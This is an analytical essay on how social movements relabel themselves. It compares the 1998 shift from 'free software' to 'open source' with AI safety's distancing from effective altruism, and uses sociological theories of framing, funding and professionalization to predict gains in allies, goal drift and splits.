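# Strategic relabeling of movements, from free software to open source, and what it predicts for AI safety

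## What it means for a movement to change its label

Relabeling is a deliberate change in a cause's name or public identity. A cause usually relabels to distance itself from its parent identity, the older movement or ideology it grew from, and so win institutional allies such as companies, government bodies, foundations or professions. In 1998, for example, a group of programmers began promoting free software to companies as "open source". Since 2022, many people in AI safety, the research and policy field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, have stopped describing themselves as effective altruists, although effective altruism (EA) was an early source of the field's money and people. What does a cause gain and lose when it drops its parent identity to win allies?

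### Four separate acts

The answer depends on what exactly the cause has dropped. Accounts of relabeling often run together four acts:

- changing the name of the cause, its organizations or its products
- changing the argument, meaning the reasons that the cause offers to outsiders
- professionalizing, meaning a shift from volunteers and members to paid specialists, formal organizations and institutional funding
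- cutting ties, so that money and people stop moving between the cause and its parent movement.

An organization can change its name without changing its mission. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, became Coefficient Giving. It explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the new name better suits a funder and adviser that works with many donors, and that its mission and values "remain the same". In August 2026 EA Funds, a grant-making body inside the EA movement, announced that it would close its Long-Term Future Fund and launch a Transformative AI Fund. This changed more than the name, because the new fund will for now support work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where that work overlaps with AI.

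Changing the argument for a cause affects who joins it and why. One example is alternative protein (plant-based, fermented or cell-grown substitutes for animal products). Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, drew on 76 interviews with scientists, funders and promoters of cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Its supporters expect consumers to switch without changing their moral views if it is as cheap, accessible and tasty as ordinary meat. This requires much less of the public than animal rights does. The risk is that an argument chosen for its appeal can lead people to a different conclusion. A shopper who gives up beef for health reasons may buy chicken instead, which kills more animals because a chicken yields far less meat than a cow.

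The old ties remained after the argument changed. One interviewee told Taillandier and colleagues that effective altruists made up 20 to 40 per cent of the cultivated-meat community, and another said in 2019 that Upside Foods, a leading company, employed many of them. Both statements are insiders' impressions, but the institutional link is better documented. Animal Charity Evaluators, a charity that advises donors, began as Effective Animal Activism, hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2016 it gave its top rating to the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternative protein.

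The main cases combined the four acts in different ways.

| Case | Name | Argument | Professionalization | Ties to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free software and open source | New name in 1998 | Practical benefits ahead of users' freedom | Later, as companies and foundations took part | Mostly kept, through shared code and licences |
| American environmentalism | No single change | Partly, towards law and science | Yes, the main change | No clean break |
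| Alternative protein | New names for products and organizations | Taste, price and climate ahead of animal rights | Yes | Kept, in money and staff |
| AI safety since 2022 | Many people dropped "EA"; the field kept its own name | Partly, with less appeal to future generations | Yes | Loosened in part |

Environmentalism is a useful case because it professionalized without changing its name. If its organizations drifted from their founders' aims, a new label cannot be the reason. None of the four cases involves a complete break of ties, so they cannot show what such a break would do.

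### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism is both a research project and a movement. *Find the best ways to help others*, the introduction on the movement's website, defines it as using scientific evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and acting on what one finds. Its ideas go back to an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that one should save a drowning child even if it ruins one's clothes. Singer saw no reason why distance should weaken this duty, so he argued that people in rich countries should also make sacrifices to save lives abroad. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the organized movement to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched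 Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least 10 per cent of their income to fight global poverty.

Effective altruists compare causes as well as charities. They commonly ask how large a problem is, how much anyone can do about it, and how much money and attention it already receives. These questions have led them to three main causes: global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, and the risk of global catastrophe, including from advanced AI.

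The worry about AI is older than the movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known figure is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, dates from 2000. An online community of "rationalists" grew up around his warnings that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) names Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the field's founders, and credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. That agenda includes reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its task, and scalable oversight, which means supervising work that people cannot fully check.

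EA organizations were slow to take up AI risk. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Karnofsky explained in 2011 why he would not recommend a grant to MIRI. He agreed with many of its views, but few of the people who should have known more than he did had endorsed its mission. By 2015 he had changed his mind. An open letter on AI risk and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had persuaded him that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the lack of expert support mattered less. Open Philanthropy, which he led, then gave more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, which was a non-profit at the time.

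The movement also supplied a moral argument. Longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, makes preventing human extinction look far more valuable than it would if only living people counted. A graduate student in computer science told Taillandier and colleagues that the technical case for AI safety had at first seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy about the value of future lives, eventually convinced him. For recruits like him, the parent identity was the reason for joining. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the field's web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, describes the ideas of EA, longtermism and existential risk as "foundational" to the field.

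AI safety grew only partly out of effective altruism (EA). Yudkowsky and others had warned about AI before EA had a name, and many effective altruists never accepted AI as a priority. Singer had reservations about ranking extinction risks above poverty, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy described a disconnect between the movement's leaders and the rest of its members. EA and AI safety were therefore somewhat separate well before any scandal gave people a reason to publicize the distance.

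The scope of AI safety is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception, under which the field tries to prevent any harm from AI systems, with a "Catastrophic Conception", under which it deals only or mainly with disasters. The broad conception includes researchers who study the present-day harms of AI, a community usually called "AI ethics", while the catastrophic one leaves them as outsiders whom AI safety researchers might seek as allies or quarrel with.

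### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the most prominent new donor to EA was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. His FTX Future Fund made grants to many organizations and people working on EA and longtermist causes. In November 2022 a rush of withdrawals exposed an $8 billion gap in FTX's accounts, the exchange went bankrupt, and the Future Fund dissolved. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cited a *New York Times* figure of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations, and warned that they might have to return much of it. Because the figure includes promises, it may overstate what the organizations had received. In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. EA had lost a major funder, and people now associated its name with a financial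 crime. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay first published on Substack, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once identified as effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The scandal cannot explain all of this change, since EA members had debated earlier in 2022 whether preventing extinction needed its own movement.

### Four outcomes to follow

Movements that relabel themselves hope to gain allies. AI safety started with little support. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he would lose his funding if he spent more time on the subject. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up or funded national institutes and programmes. The new label doesn't explain all of this government funding. OpenAI released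 ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and governments had good reason to take an interest in AI whatever its safety researchers called themselves. The new public money also doesn't mean that the older donors have left.

Founders tend to fear goal drift, a gradual change in what a movement pursues, more than any other loss. It can happen when an ally accepts the label but gives it another meaning. In the early 2000s, campaigners grouped dengue fever, leprosy, schistosomiasis and other illnesses as "neglected tropical diseases" to attract international donors who were focused on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The label worked, and effective altruists were among those who took up the cause. But Taillandier and colleagues recount that in 2015 the effective altruism researcher Max Dalton argued that HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria met all the criteria for neglect too, because they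 also lacked money. His reading was defensible, but it erased the distinction for which the campaigners had invented the term. Co-optation is a more severe form of goal drift, in which an institution takes over a movement's language or people without adopting its aims.

A movement may also split. Cohesion is the extent to which its parts still cooperate, share aims and recognize one another as one movement, and a change of label can damage it. Those who keep the old identity may feel that their colleagues have disowned them, and they bear more of its bad reputation once the better-known members have left. Newcomers who joined under the new label may owe the older group nothing. A movement can split even as it wins allies, and winning them can cause the split if they will deal with only one of the two camps.

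Finally, opponents may keep using the old label. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026) reports that official US Defense Department accounts spread the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, but The Standard pointed out that Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to his sister. Opponents also link organizations with neutral names to the movement. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacks METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over its chief executive's links to EA in her college years, and gives Coefficient Giving's former name beside the new one. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* connects two advocacy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and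 Encode AI, to the movement through forum accounts, former jobs, political donations and funders.

Several of these links are poor evidence of what anyone believes today, but they are easy to find because changing a movement's name doesn't erase old ties or public records. The articles show that critics still consider the label worth using, but they include no data on how many voters or officials it sways.

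### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of social movements give reasons to expect one outcome over another. A theory might predict that a group that depends on a foundation for salaries will avoid tactics the foundation dislikes. It cannot establish how often this happens or how large the effect is.

Participants' testimony is the best guide to what relabelers intended and what their critics feared at the time, but it is less reliable about results. Those who led a name change and those who opposed it both have a stake in whether it succeeded, and many wrote their accounts years later.

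Records and surveys, such as counts of software licences, budgets, grants and membership figures, can show whether allies arrived and whether two camps still work together. They are less useful for detecting drift, because a count of grants does not show whether the recipients still want what the founders wanted. They also do not establish what caused a change. For example, FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT was released, which makes their effects hard to separate.

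Case histories put events in order and can trace a decision to a particular meeting or donor. But there are few of them, and they probably overrepresent successful movements, because a movement that changed its name and then faded leaves little for historians to find.

Experiments can test directly whether a label changes how people respond. Researchers randomly assign people to read about the same proposal under different labels, so any difference in responses beyond chance comes from the label. These experiments usually measure strangers' immediate reactions, which help show whether a label attracts allies but very little about whether it leads to drift or splits, since those take years and happen among members. Some of the experimenters also have a stake in the result. Taillandier and colleagues note that effective altruists have run randomized trials of consumer attitudes to cultivated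 meat with the aim of making the public more willing to accept it.

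## What social movement theory predicts

A movement that relabels itself changes its language in the hope of changing who supports it. Sociologists use framing theory to study the effects of a movement's language. They use resource mobilization theory to study its money, staff and organizations, and what happens to its aims when outsiders supply these resources. Both theories give reasons to expect gains and losses from a new label, but they differ on how serious the losses are likely to be.

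### Language that attracts new supporters

A frame is an interpretation of an issue: what the problem is, who or what causes it, and what people should do about it. In *Frame Alignment Processes* (1986), the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues argued that people support a movement when its frame fits their own interests, values and beliefs. A shared grievance is not enough, because two people with the same complaint may explain it differently. Drawing on fieldwork in religious, peace and neighbourhood movements, Snow and his colleagues described four ways in which a movement can bring about this fit:

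- Bridging: the movement finds people who already agree with it but have no contact with it, for example by using another group's mailing list.
- Amplification: it puts more emphasis on a value or belief that its audience already holds.
- Extension: it takes up concerns that are incidental to its own aims but important to the people it wants to attract.
- Transformation: it persuades people to give up their old understanding of an issue for a new one.

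Transformation is the hardest of these because the audience has to change its mind. Relabeling usually lets a movement avoid this, as advocates of cultivated meat do when they appeal to price and taste.

If frame alignment explains why relabeling works, new allies should arrive after the label changes and come mainly from groups whose existing values match the new argument. The explanation fails if the allies arrived before the change or came for unrelated reasons. The theory also gives a reason to expect goal drift if people who joined because of the new argument never come to share the founders' beliefs. Newcomers can adopt those beliefs after joining, and surveying them at several points in time would show whether they do.

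Language that wins over institutions may put off volunteers. Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord*, found that frames resonated more with protesters when they concerned everyday life than when they were abstract, technical or distant. Frames that blamed a specific person or organization also resonated more than those that blamed a general cause. A company or ministry is unlikely to welcome language that blames it. Ketelaars did not study institutions, so this conflict is an inference, but it suggests that no single label will suit both audiences.

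Myra Marx Ferree's *Resonance and Radicalism* (2003) compares feminist arguments about abortion in the United States and Germany to examine what movements lose by choosing acceptable language. According to *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison annotated reading list for sociology students, ideas that resonated in one country were radical in the other. American law already recognized a right to privacy, so an argument from individual choice sounded familiar. In Germany, where the Constitutional Court had ruled in 1975 that the state must protect unborn life, the same argument challenged the law.

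Ferree argued that a movement that seeks resonance by using only the arguments institutions already accept may give up some of its ideals, ask for less and leave out some of the people it represents. For example, the American argument from privacy offered little to women who could not afford an abortion, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the right to choose one did not oblige the government to pay for it. Ferree also found that some activists preferred to remain radical, so those who keep an old label may have made a strategic choice, and not simply failed to adapt.

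Her account predicts that a relabeled movement will gradually drop the demands that its new language expresses badly, even if its leaders still believe in them. Evidence that the movement still pressed those demands as hard as before through its publications, spending and lobbying would count against her account.

New language can unite a movement or divide it. Robert Benford's 1993 study of the American nuclear disarmament movement described "frame disputes", in which activists argued among themselves about how to understand their issue and how to present it. By contrast, Hank Johnston found that a common frame helped unite Catholics and Marxists in Catalonia against Franco's dictatorship. The difference may lie in whom the new frame includes. Catholics and Marxists could both oppose Franco without disowning each other, whereas a label that a group adopts to escape its parent identity leaves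 out the people who keep that identity. If so, a label that both camps can use should cause fewer splits than one meant to set the new group apart from the older one.

### Organizations that live on outside money

In sociology's classical model of a movement, people with a common grievance supply the money, labour and leaders. Leaders depend on members, so they have to listen to them. *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (McCarthy and Zald, 1973) argued that many American movements no longer worked this way. Foundations, churches, companies and the government had begun to pay for activism, and more people could make a career of it. One federal programme of legal services for the poor employed 1,200 lawyers in 1967 and about 2,000 in 1969.

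McCarthy and Zald called the result a professional social movement. It has full-time leaders, has few members or members on paper only, and gets much of its money from outside the group it claims to represent. It tries to influence policy on that group's behalf. Their example was the Citizens' Board of Inquiry into Hunger and Malnutrition, which got its money from an anti-poverty organization, a trade union and six foundations. Its expert staff produced a report that received wide coverage, and CBS made a documentary on the subject. Hungry Americans neither funded the board nor took part in it, so they would have had no dues or labour to withhold if it had misrepresented them, though McCarthy and Zald did not claim that it did.

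Outside money can lead to goal drift because paid staff replace volunteers, members lose their main means of control, and leaders pay more attention to donors. McCarthy and Zald's example is the civil rights movement's response to charges of antisemitism. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which both relied on Jewish donors, acted to protect those relationships, while the more militant Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) was readier to side with its mass base. This suggests that when donors and beneficiaries disagree, an organization will follow whichever it depends on. McCarthy and Zald expected groups with many different supporters to depend less on any one of them, so drift should be greatest where a single funder dominates. If groups with one large funder drift no more than groups with many funders, dependence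 on donors is not the cause.

Robert Michels described another route to drift in *Political Parties* (1911), his study of European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. These parties had mass memberships and believed in democracy, yet he thought a small group would come to run any large organization. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". A big party needs specialists to manage its money, newspapers and negotiations. The specialists learn things that ordinary members do not know, and members come to rely on them. The specialists' income and status depend on the party, so they avoid risks that might destroy it. The organization's survival then replaces its original purpose, a shift sociologists call goal displacement.

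Success can also lead an organization to change its goals. McCarthy and Zald cited the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which had to find new goals to justify its existence after the defeat of polio. A new label did not cause this change. The change was not necessarily bad, since an organization that has learned to raise money and support research can use those skills elsewhere.

Michels's argument that growth makes organizations cautious applies whether or not they adopt a new label, so growth alone may explain a relabeled organization's caution. The argument would be weaker if large organizations regularly closed after reaching their aims, or gave up income to keep an unpopular position.

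There are good reasons not to treat these accounts as general laws. McCarthy and Zald called much of their own argument speculative. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, criticized their account of the movements of the 1960s and 1970s and argued that a group's ability to mobilize depends most on how well it is already organized. McCarthy (2005) later found that membership had survived better than many people thought. About a quarter of local movement organizations in the United States at the turn of the century were affiliates of national ones, and most of those affiliates still worked to mobilize members. Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers*, likewise described the relation between membership groups and staff-only groups as mutualistic.

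Professional careers may also loosen a cause's ties to its parent movement. McCarthy and Zald observed that as paid positions multiply, activists have less need to tie their careers to a single movement or organization. They borrowed the term "program professional" for an expert who moves between government, foundations and universities and is more loyal to a policy than to an employer. Such a person can stop identifying with the parent movement and keep doing the same work. A fall in the number of people who use the old label is therefore weak evidence that people have abandoned the cause.

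### Which groups the money reaches

Funders can make a movement more moderate without asking any organization to change its views, a process sociologists call channelling. When protest gives foundations and companies a reason to act, they fund the groups they find acceptable. Those groups hire staff and grow, while the others shrink or imitate them.

The main study, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert's *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), combined newspaper data on events in the American black movement with funding data to examine whether outside money had helped start the movement and whether it had later co-opted or channelled it. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that mobilization came before outside funding, so donors were reacting to a movement that already existed. The university's annotated list summarizes the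 study as finding that elite money went mostly to moderates.

A survey of companies, reported by McCarthy and Zald, shows the same preference. A quarter of the firms had begun donating to the NAACP, the National Urban League or the United Negro College Fund since 1967. Only three had begun donating to CORE, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee or the National Welfare Rights Organization, which businessmen considered more militant. One San Francisco executive hoped that local donations would "avoid the kind of demonstrations that have hurt a few competitors".

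These figures show which groups donors chose, but not whether any recipient changed its aims. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis 2019) argues that the NAACP did, giving up an earlier campaign against racial violence to concentrate on education. It links the shift to the NAACP's biggest funder, the Garland Fund, and calls the process "movement capture". One case cannot show how common capture is. To distinguish it from funders choosing groups they already agree with, researchers would have to follow the same organizations over time. If a group's priorities move towards the funder's after the first grant, capture is plausible. If they had already moved, the funder may just have picked a like-minded group.

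The same period of civil rights history produced a more optimistic theory. *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (Haines, 1984) tested the common belief that black radicals had damaged the civil rights movement by frightening its supporters. Haines looked at how much money moderate organizations received from outside the movement as other groups became more radical. His data covered seven organizations, ranging from the Urban League to SNCC. He counted money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, other organizations and the government, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of his later book on the subject.

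Moderates' outside income rose in the late 1960s, as riots spread and calls for "Black Power" grew louder, which suggests that radicals had not driven donors away. Donors may have found moderates more reasonable by comparison, or may have wanted someone to negotiate with during a crisis. Haines called this benefit to moderates a positive radical flank effect, and used "negative" for cases in which radicals harm moderates. He acknowledges in *Radical Flank Effects* that earlier writers had mentioned similar effects, but his was the first systematic study.

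The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. McCarthy and Zald described a large general increase in money for movement organizations in the same decade, so moderates might have received more even without the radicals. The Urban League also dominates the totals. On the Wisconsin slides, the scale runs to $16 million on a chart that includes it and only $3.5 million on a chart that doesn't. Haines measured income, which is not the same as public support or changes in the law.

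Relabeling is closer to what happened in the Texas women's movement. McCammon, Bergner and Arch found that moderates there benefited from conflict with radicals, because distancing themselves publicly from the radicals helped them appeal to political elites and achieve their goals (cited in Chenoweth and Schock 2017). This implies that people who adopt a new label gain something from those who keep the old one, and that the advantage would shrink if everyone switched together.

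The advantage also depends on outsiders noticing the difference. Haines classifies a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate outsiders consider its aims, words and tactics, not by how the group sees itself. Opponents can therefore turn a positive effect into a negative one by continuing to use the old label for everyone. These theories explain little about how opponents choose their words, so this prediction is more tentative than the others.

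### How formal organizations keep a movement alive

Suzanne Staggenborg gave a more favourable account of professionalization in her 1988 study of the pro-choice movement. She compared the histories of national and local organizations, using their documents and interviews with activists. She distinguished entrepreneurs, who start organizations and try out new tactics, from professional managers, who usually arrive later and stabilize them. The managers made their organizations more formal, with written procedures and a clear division of work. Formal organizations were more likely to survive periods when supporters were hard to recruit. They also maintained coalitions more easily, because paid staff had time to attend meetings and keep in touch with other groups.

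The national group NARAL is a good example. *Roe v. Wade* established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, and such a decisive victory made supporters harder to mobilize. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* describes how NARAL became more professional and formal, which helped it maintain itself, lobby and bring lawsuits. Local activists still took direct action, protecting clinics and escorting women into them. Formal organization does not fully explain this continued activism, because attacks by abortion's opponents also brought people into the movement.

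Staggenborg's findings suggest that survival alone is poor evidence of goal displacement. An organization that stays open after a victory may seem to have put its own survival first, but the movement may need it again if opponents try to reverse the victory. To identify goal displacement, one also has to examine what the organization does with its money and staff.

*Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) associates professionalization in the same movement with survival but also with less innovation in tactics and strategy. *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim 2012) reviews earlier research and finds mixed results on whether professionalization helps groups survive. Studies of poor people's organizations and of women's and racial-ethnic organizations found no significant link between the two. Among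 small local peace groups, moderately professional ones were more likely to disband than those run only by volunteers. Staggenborg's finding may apply best to organizations large enough to keep their staff when funding falls.

The effect on volunteers varies too. Kleidman (1994) found three patterns in earlier studies, and professionals discouraged volunteer activism in only one of them. For *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism*, Andrews and Edwards drew a random sample from 738 groups in North Carolina and interviewed representatives of 59 per cent of the sample. Groups that combined volunteers with professionals reported more success at mobilizing people than groups that relied on only one or the other. The groups judged their own success, so this is weaker evidence than a count of participants would be.

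Channelling and Staggenborg's account conflict most directly over cohesion. If money goes only to moderate groups, one would expect resentment and division, but Staggenborg found that professional groups cooperate well. Both can be true if professional organizations grow closer to one another while losing touch with volunteers and radicals. A study that counted only formal coalitions would miss this loss of contact. Levitsky (2007) notes in *Niche Activism* that much research assumes a shared identity linking a movement's organizations. After a relabeling, researchers cannot assume this identity and have to look for cooperation in joint projects, shared staff and common funders.

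The theories do not predict how large an effect will be or how soon it will appear, so the predictions below cover only its direction and the order of events.

| Outcome | Source of the prediction | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Frame alignment | Allies arrive after the new label, mainly from groups whose values match the new argument | Allies had already arrived, or came for unrelated reasons |
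| Allies | Radical flank effect | Moderates gain when they publicly separate from a visible radical group | Moderates lose support when radicals become active, despite the separation |
| Goal drift | Ferree on resonance | Demands that the new language expresses badly fade away | The movement presses those demands as hard as before |
| Goal drift | Channelling | Moderate groups grow faster than radical ones, and may move towards their funders' priorities | Institutional funders support radical groups equally |
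| Goal drift | Michels on goal displacement | Large organizations put survival first, with or without a new label | They regularly close after success, or give up income to keep a position |
| Cohesion | Frame disputes | A label that disowns the older group causes a split | Both groups go on sharing people and projects |
| Cohesion | Staggenborg on formal organizations | Coalitions between professional groups are stable | They break up as often as coalitions between volunteer groups |
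| Opponents' use of the old label | Radical flank effect | The old label does less harm once audiences can tell the groups apart | Audiences that know the difference are just as hostile |

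## How free software became open source in 1998

Richard Stallman, an American programmer, has campaigned for free software since 1983. He explains in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that "free" refers to liberty and not to price. A program is free in this sense if its users have four freedoms:

- to run it
- to study and change its source code, the text that programmers write and edit
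- to pass on exact copies
- to pass on changed copies.

For Stallman, these freedoms are a moral matter. He regards proprietary software as a social problem because it denies them to users, and he wants people to stop using it. In 1984 he and his supporters began writing an operating system, GNU, to make that possible. They wrote a copyleft licence for it, the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to give its users the same freedoms.

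Many people who wrote free software did not share Richard Stallman's aims. *Two Bits* (Kelty, 2008), a scholarly history, argues that there was no single movement before 1998, only Stallman's Free Software Foundation and thousands of other projects under names such as "freeware" and "sourceware". At a conference in 1996, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, admitted to liking PowerPoint, a proprietary Microsoft program. *Free as in Freedom* (Williams, 2002), a biography of Stallman, describes this as a breach of taboo. Eric Raymond, a programmer who had stopped working with Stallman in 1992 because of Stallman's "micro-management", thought Torvalds had made it possible to disagree with Stallman in public.

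Raymond then offered a different argument for sharing code in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, claiming that software improves faster when many people can read, test and correct it. He did not appeal to freedom in the essay, but he still called the product "free software", and the name did not change until months later.

### From Netscape's announcement to the April summit

On 22 January 1998 the software company Netscape announced that it would give away its web browser and publish the source code of the next version. Microsoft was giving away a rival browser, and Netscape's market share had shrunk to around 60 per cent, according to CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998). Netscape hoped the giveaway would help it sell server software, upgrades and support.

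The idea had come from inside Netscape. Kelty recounts that Jamie Zawinski, a programmer there with long experience of free software, urged his colleagues to share the code but could not show managers how it would make money. Frank Hecker, a sales manager, wrote the business case. Netscape had grown quickly by giving away its finished program, and Hecker asked what would happen if it did the same with the source code. Hecker and Eric Hahn, the chief technology officer, both cited Raymond's essay, and Netscape invited Raymond to California to advise on the release.

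While he was there, Raymond met people from the Foresight Institute, a think tank whose executive director was Christine Peterson. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) recalls that her colleagues had been discussing the need for a clearer name since late 1997. She came up with "open source software" that week. On 5 February, by her account, she joined Raymond and four others, one of them by phone, to discuss strategy at VA Research, a company that sold Linux computers. She doubted the group would listen to her because she wasn't a programmer, so an ally, Todd Anderson, used the phrase in passing. A few minutes later, someone else used it. When the group discussed terminology, Anderson argued for "open source" and Raymond backed him. Terminology takes up only about a tenth of Peterson's notes, because the group spent most of the meeting discussing how to promote the software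 and which companies to approach.

Raymond next recruited Bruce Perens, who in 1997 had drafted the Debian Free Software Guidelines. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes Linux, used these rules to decide which licences to accept. Perens removed the references to Debian, renamed the text the Open Source Definition and announced it on 9 February. He says he had earlier sent the guidelines to Stallman, who called them a good definition of free software. Later that month, Raymond and Perens founded the Open Source Initiative to promote the new label and decide which licences qualified for it, though they failed to register it as a certification mark. By then the movement had a new name and a new argument for the same code and licences.

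Programmers had mixed reactions. Allan Heim, a Netscape employee speaking for himself, welcomed the term on 13 February in an online discussion, *"Open source" instead of "free"* (1998). A day later Hartmut Pilch replied that "open source" seemed to mean software with published code, which was not the same as free software. Raymond's *History of the Open Source effort* (1998) describes the debate over the two terms as a proxy for a larger one about how programmers should deal with business.

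Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer manuals, helped bring the term to a wider audience. On 7 April he brought the developers of Linux, Apache and other widely used programs to Palo Alto for an event he had advertised as a "Freeware Summit". He did not invite Stallman. O'Reilly told Williams that he had wanted a mainly local gathering, and that Stallman had been inflexible in their emails. He invited other supporters of GNU instead, and later wished he had asked Stallman too. The two men had also quarrelled in public over whether software manuals, which were O'Reilly's business, should be free to copy. Raymond says he argued for inviting Stallman, and Perens stayed away because Stallman was not invited.

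The best-known account of the vote comes from O'Reilly, who told Williams that nine of the 15 people present chose "open source". The developer Guido van Rossum's *Open Source Summit Trip Report* (1998), written three days after the meeting, instead describes a straw poll in which "open source" tied with "sourceware", while "free software" and "freeware" got almost no support. There may have been a second vote, but O'Reilly's *OPEN SOURCE PIONEERS MEET IN HISTORIC SUMMIT* (1998), a press release issued a week after the event, fits a tie better because it gave "open source" and "sourceware" as equally good names. Raymond's *Open Source Summit*, written two days after the meeting, said the group had agreed on "Open Source" after a vote, but gave no figures. Eleven months later, O'Reilly's *Summit Highlights Business Case for Open Source* (1999) said simply that the participants had adopted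 the term.

The name "free software" lost badly at O'Reilly's meeting. The result is weak evidence of what programmers in general wanted, because O'Reilly had chosen the guests and almost all of them were trying to make money from their software. These developers had not given up their moral beliefs about software, though. Van Rossum was surprised by how many said they had first shared their code because it was the right thing to do. They were choosing language for other people, which didn't require them to change their own reasons for writing software.

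### Confusion over price, or fear of politics

Peterson says the name "free software" was a problem because newcomers thought it referred to price. Experienced users then had to explain the difference between free speech and free beer, which took the conversation away from software. She says nobody at the Foresight meetings objected to the old name on political grounds.

Raymond agreed that the word "free" was confusing but thought this was the smaller problem. In *The Origins of 'Open Source'* he wrote that most of the damage came from people associating "free software" with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He acknowledged that this was unfair to the Free Software Foundation but considered its actual position irrelevant, because he cared about what managers and the trade press believed.

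He stated this motive at the time. In April 1998 he told Leonard, in the *Salon* interview *Let my software go!*, that ideology was "just a handicap" in the fight for companies' attention. In July he told Dern (1998), in a *Computerworld* interview, that "political and moral baggage" was putting people off. Peterson wrote her account eight years later, in 2006.

Both accounts may still be accurate. Peterson was describing her colleagues' discussions, which began before Netscape's announcement, whereas Raymond was describing the campaign he built afterwards. He endorsed her account in a comment beneath it, and added that he had liked "open source" partly because it was ideologically neutral. He saw that the phrase, which Peterson had proposed to clear up a misunderstanding, could also distance the software somewhat from Stallman.

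Perens held a third view, that open source was a campaign to introduce business people to free software, and he hoped it would lead them to appreciate Stallman. In February 1999 he published an open letter, *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*. He later left the Open Source Initiative and said he regretted that it had set itself against Stallman. O'Reilly wanted reporters to notice the programs that ran much of the internet, many of which had nothing to do with GNU.

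These motives lead to different expectations about goal drift. If the only problem was a misleading word, supporters could have replaced it and kept talking about users' freedom. But Raymond wanted them to stop talking to companies about freedom, and Ferree's account of resonance predicts that a demand will fade in that situation.

The founders also disagree about dates. Raymond's *Origins* and the Open Source Initiative's official history (2006) put the VA Research meeting on 3 February. Raymond's 1998 history gives 3 February in one place and 5 February in another. Perens suspects that 3 February is wrong, because he believes Raymond approached him on the 2nd. Peterson's date of 5 February is probably the best, since she had notes of the meeting and Raymond later said that her account matched his memory "in every respect". The Foresight Institute's *1998*, a much later retrospective, follows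 her chronology but also says that the term originated at the institute in 1997. The exact date doesn't affect the argument, but the errors show how quickly people who were present lost track of simple facts. That is a reason to be cautious about their explanations of harder things, such as why companies changed their minds.

### Raymond's plan for winning over companies

Raymond described the task as a marketing campaign. Programmers had usually tried to persuade their bosses from below, and he thought this had failed. His plan was to:

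- approach chief executives and other senior managers directly
- use Linux, the best-known program, as the main example
- concentrate on the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, because they had the most accessible money and the rest of the software industry followed them
- win over the publications that executives read, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Economist* and *Forbes*
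- teach other programmers to use the same arguments.

Raymond took Netscape as proof that a top-down approach would work, because he believed that its chief executive, Jim Barksdale, had seen the point of open source and imposed it on everyone below him. But in Kelty's account, a programmer, a sales manager and a technical executive persuaded Barksdale. *Eric Raymond's tips for effective open source advocacy*, a set of notes on Raymond's advice, instead credits the decision to Netscape's co-founder, Jim Clark. Netscape therefore supports the approach from below more than Raymond allowed, provided that the people below can make a business case.

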